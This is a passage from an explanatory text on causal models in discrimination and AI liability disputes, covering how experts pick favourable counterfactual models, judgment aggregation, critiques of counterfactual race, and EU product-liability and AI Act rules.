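### Choosing a favourable model

A party with a stake can choose a favourable model without misstating any data. In the trial of dosing software, 15% of patients had a complication when the software set their doses and 10% when doctors did. A patient in the software group has the complication and sues.

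The manufacturer's expert assumes that the software never protects anyone from a complication they would have had under a doctor. This puts the probability that the software made the difference at 1/3, the lowest value the trial allows, so the claim fails even though the assumption sounds like a concession.

The patient's expert assumes that a complication under the software is no evidence about what would have happened under a doctor. Since 90% of patients have no complication when doctors set the doses, on this assumption the patient had a 90% chance of avoiding the complication under a doctor, and the claim succeeds. Both experts' models match the trial results exactly, and each expert could present their own assumption as a harmless simplification.

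One remedy is to make organisations commit to a model before any incident, as Kareem and Çeliktaş propose for lenders, so that they can't change models between cases. Without such a commitment, the tax authority could use the shifting model to defend its treatment of Bob, who earns 0.9, and the mirror model to defend its treatment of a local who earns 0.6. Each model supports the authority's defence in one case and undermines it in the other, so committing to either model would leave the authority with only one of these defences.

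The manufacturer of the dosing software would lose nothing by committing to a model. Everyone who sues it will have had a complication under the software, so it can register the assumption that favours it in all those cases. Committing to a graph also doesn't make the graph correct. In Kareem and Çeliktaş's own test, omitting one arrow hid most of the discrimination. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the proposed model before the system's release and inviting critics to submit rival models. The manufacturer would then have to respond to the patient's assumption before anyone knew which patients would be injured.

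### Putting the model to a vote

If experts disagree, a panel could vote on each part of the model, but the majority's answers can contradict each other even when no individual's do. Suppose three experts investigate a death in a hospital that uses an AI adviser, and they agree that the adviser could have caused the death only by delaying a scan.

| Expert | Did the advice delay the scan? | Did the delay cause the death? | Did the advice cause the death? |
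|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court that asked the panel only for its conclusion would clear the adviser, while a court that asked for the two steps and drew its own conclusion would hold it responsible. List and Pettit (2004) discuss this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. It illustrates their earlier result that no procedure for combining judgments can meet certain minimal conditions and always give consistent answers.

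Votes on causal graphs can fail in a similar way. Suppose three experts study police patrols, recorded crime and an area's reputation.

- A thinks that patrols affect recorded crime, which affects reputation.
- B thinks that recorded crime affects reputation, which affects patrols.
- C thinks that reputation affects patrols, which affect recorded crime.

Each arrow has two votes out of three, so the majority's graph contains a cycle. The standard models do not allow cycles, because every variable in the cycle would be a cause of itself.

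Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, proved that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. With three or more variables, no rule for combining experts' causal judgments can meet all four of these conditions:

- it works for every set of graphs without circles that the experts might submit;
- its own graph never contains a circle;
- its verdict on whether one variable affects another depends only on the experts' verdicts about that pair, with no bias towards yes or no;
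- it does not simply copy one expert.

Averaging the experts' probabilities causes a different problem. Suppose two experts agree that a car's brakes and its sensor fail independently. One gives each failure a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. The chance that both fail is 0.81 for the first expert and 0.01 for the second, or 0.41 on average. But the averaged chance of each failure is 0.5, so if the failures were independent, both would occur with probability 0.25. Averaging therefore makes the failures dependent, even though both experts believe they are independent.

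### Zennaro and Ivanovska's method

*Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) adapts this kind of voting to fairness. Experts draw causal graphs over the same variables and say which variables should be used to make the prediction. They don't need to think about fairness, because the decision-maker specifies the protected attributes.

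1. **Removal.** Delete the protected attributes and everything they affect. A prediction that uses only what remains is counterfactually fair, by the guarantee that Kusner and colleagues gave.
2. **Pooling.** Take the arrows in order of their distance from the prediction, nearest first, and put each to a vote. Add the winners to a shared graph, unless an arrow would complete a circle.

The pooling step avoids the impossibility theorem by dropping its third condition. An arrow with majority support can still be excluded because of an arrow accepted earlier.

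In the example, the head of a computer science department wants to predict which applicants will make good PhD students. She asks two professors, Alice and Bob (not the taxpayer), for causal graphs. Both think the prediction should use job experience, the applicant's previous department, the final mark and the cover letter. They also agree that age and gender affect job experience and that the previous department affects the final mark. Alice adds an arrow from gender to previous department, while Bob adds one from age to the prediction. Gender is the protected attribute, and an arrow passes only if both professors vote for it.

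If removal comes first, Alice's graph loses gender, job experience, department and mark, while Bob's loses only gender and job experience. The cover letter is the only input that remains in both graphs and has both votes, so the department would choose its students by their cover letters alone.

If pooling comes first, Alice's arrow from gender to department is dropped because only Alice voted for it. Removal then deletes only gender and job experience, so the prediction can use the department, the mark and the cover letter.

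Zennaro and Ivanovska call removal first prudent and pooling first a compromise. If removal comes first, one unreliable expert can disqualify almost every input, but the result is fair in both professors' graphs. If pooling comes first, the result is fair only in the shared graph. If Alice is right about gender, it would still influence the prediction through the applicant's department and mark. With only two experts, an organisation that wanted to keep using a suspect variable could also pool first and appoint one expert who would vote against the relevant arrow.

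A follow-up paper, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018), uses the shared graph to produce scores. Its two applicants, a woman and a man, have otherwise identical records.

| Model | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's original | 4.72 | 2.72 |
| Bob's original | 3.34 | 2.84 |
| Alice's, using only the permitted inputs | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Bob's, using only the permitted inputs | 2.31 | 2.31 |

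They get the last two rows by keeping each applicant's department, mark and cover letter and averaging over age, gender and job experience. The head of department then averages the two professors' scores, which gives about 2.67 for each applicant.

The equal scores are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. They show that the prediction ignores gender when two records are otherwise identical. In Alice's model, changing the woman's gender could also have changed her department and mark, so the man in the table may not have the record she would have had as a man.

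The method's main strength is that it leaves the facts to the experts and lets the decision-maker choose the protected attributes. But voting on arrows cannot resolve a disagreement about a coupling. The shifting and mirror models of the taxpayer Bob have the same graph, so two experts who disagreed about them would vote the same way.

### What "a different race" means

In an American employment case, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, the court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". According to Phenomenal World (2019), Pearl cites this passage to support his causal account of discrimination. But it is unclear what "everything else" includes. Suppose a Black applicant attended a historically Black university. If we keep the university fixed, we compare her with a white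 graduate of that university, whose application an employer might read differently. If we change the university too, we have to decide which one a white version of her would have attended.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this difficulty defeats the whole approach.

1. The counterfactual test compares two people who are identical except for race.
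2. Race is not a physical trait. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices made features such as skin colour into signs of a social position.
3. That position affects the meaning of a person's other characteristics, so we cannot change it and leave everything else the same.
4. If we change only the signs, such as a name or skin colour, we treat race as nothing more than those signs.

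She concludes that discrimination is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cowardly" does. To apply it, we need an account of what the racial category consists of and a moral view of what is fair given that account. An analyst who chooses control variables is already relying on such a view, even if they present the choice as technical.

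Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use the argument against causal graphs. Such graphs assume modularity, which means that we can alter one causal mechanism and leave the others unchanged. Their analogy is a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass. Modularity implies that all Catholics could start attending synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what "Catholic" means. In their view, Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it is a constituent of the category rather than an effect.

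Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex in the Berkeley admissions data. Pearl's graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. They reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If so, holding the department fixed does not isolate the effect of sex. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can argue openly about which parts a decision-maker may act on.

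Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart similarly argued in 2021 that counterfactual methods in machine learning can require an incoherent theory of social categories, and that race and gender often cannot be manipulated in the way the methods need. We may then be unable to tell whether a claim about someone's counterfactual race is true or false, so an audit could produce a precise number for a question without a clear meaning. They recommended more caution with such counterfactuals.

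### Replies from causal modellers

Pearl replies to critics of modularity that a model can represent an intervention even if nobody could carry it out. This answers a practical objection, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about meaning. They compare changing a constituent of a social category with removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule. What remains is no longer water, so we learn little from it about how water behaves.

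Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives a better reply. An experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names and found that the names affected callback rates. The experimenters changed only a signal of race, not race itself. Similarly, someone who lost a job last week can ask whether the employer reacted to her race without imagining that she had lived her whole life as a member of another race.

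Other researchers had interpreted such experiments as manipulating the employer's perception of race. Weinberger objects that we can recognise discrimination without knowing who on a hiring committee perceived what. He also points out that this employer's perception cannot explain why earlier discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications, so a model may still need a variable for race itself.

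Weinberger holds that his account is compatible with race being socially constructed. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with résumés can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because we already believe that people with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. So their views are closer than they first appear, especially as Weinberger grants that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a normative question. A name probably counts as one, but a postcode or a university is more debatable.

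In *Social Dependence*, the philosopher Sara Bernstein defends the wider question about a different life. She considers statements such as a driver's claim that a police stop would have frightened him more if he had been Black, and argues that some of them can be true in a substantial sense even if the speaker could not possibly have been Black. This is a good reason not to dismiss them as meaningless. But we can accept the driver's claim without knowing exactly how frightened he would have been, whereas an audit of Bob needs an income figure for his counterpart.

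If an auditor changed only the nationality on Bob's file, they would find no discrimination, because the tax authority's classifier uses only income. To change his income as well, the auditor would first have to decide how much of the income gap between locals and immigrants is part of being an immigrant. Kohler-Hausmann shows that this decision is partly moral, and Weinberger shows in reply that the first test can still expose software that reacts to a name. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is much weaker against the harm verdicts, since nobody thinks that a drug dose is partly made up of its effects.

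### Burdens and presumptions

The law rarely specifies which causal model a court should use. It usually specifies what each side has to prove, and so who loses if the evidence fits several models. In a 2020 case against Comcast, the US Supreme Court held that claimants under one civil-rights statute must prove that they would not have lost a legal right but for their race. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, requires claimants to prove less. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note, they need only show that race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision regardless of race has still broken the law but does not have to pay damages.

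Suppose the evidence shows that race influenced an employer's decision, but the probability that it changed the outcome for one applicant could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.8. Under the rule in the Comcast case, she loses because she cannot show that the probability is above one half. Under Title VII, the employer has to show that the probability is below one half, which it cannot do. The two rules give opposite results, and neither requires anyone to choose a coupling.

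Courts can also reject a model without replacing it. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case in which the US Department of Justice accused a sheriff's office in North Carolina of discriminating against Latino drivers. To estimate a baseline rate at which Hispanic drivers broke traffic laws, the government's expert had two observers sit in parked cars, count offences and judge which drivers looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded this evidence as too subjective and ruled against the government, which had the burden of proof and had not met it. Rejecting the baseline did not show that the sheriff's office had treated Latino drivers fairly.

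The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) shifts part of this burden. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a court must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

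For the patient with the complication, the trial data are consistent with any probability of causation from 1/3 to 1, so she would lose if she had to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If she instead proved that the dosing software was defective and that such defects typically lead to her complication, the court would presume causation, and the manufacturer would have to argue for a coupling that puts the probability below one half. It could still assume that the software never protects anyone, but it would now have to persuade the court of this.

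EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. Under EU law on racial equality, once someone establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. That rule covers racial and ethnic origin but not nationality, so it would not help Bob's immigrant neighbours if the authority had relied on nationality alone.

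A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue over someone's fault by having courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, which left such claims to national rules.

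The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for such systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

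Logs help with abduction, but they do not determine a coupling, and the Act does not specifically require anyone to store the random seeds that a replay needs. The six-month retention period is also short, since the Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A manufacturer could therefore lawfully delete a log and later need it to rebut a presumption, so it has a reason to keep logs and seeds for longer than the Act requires.
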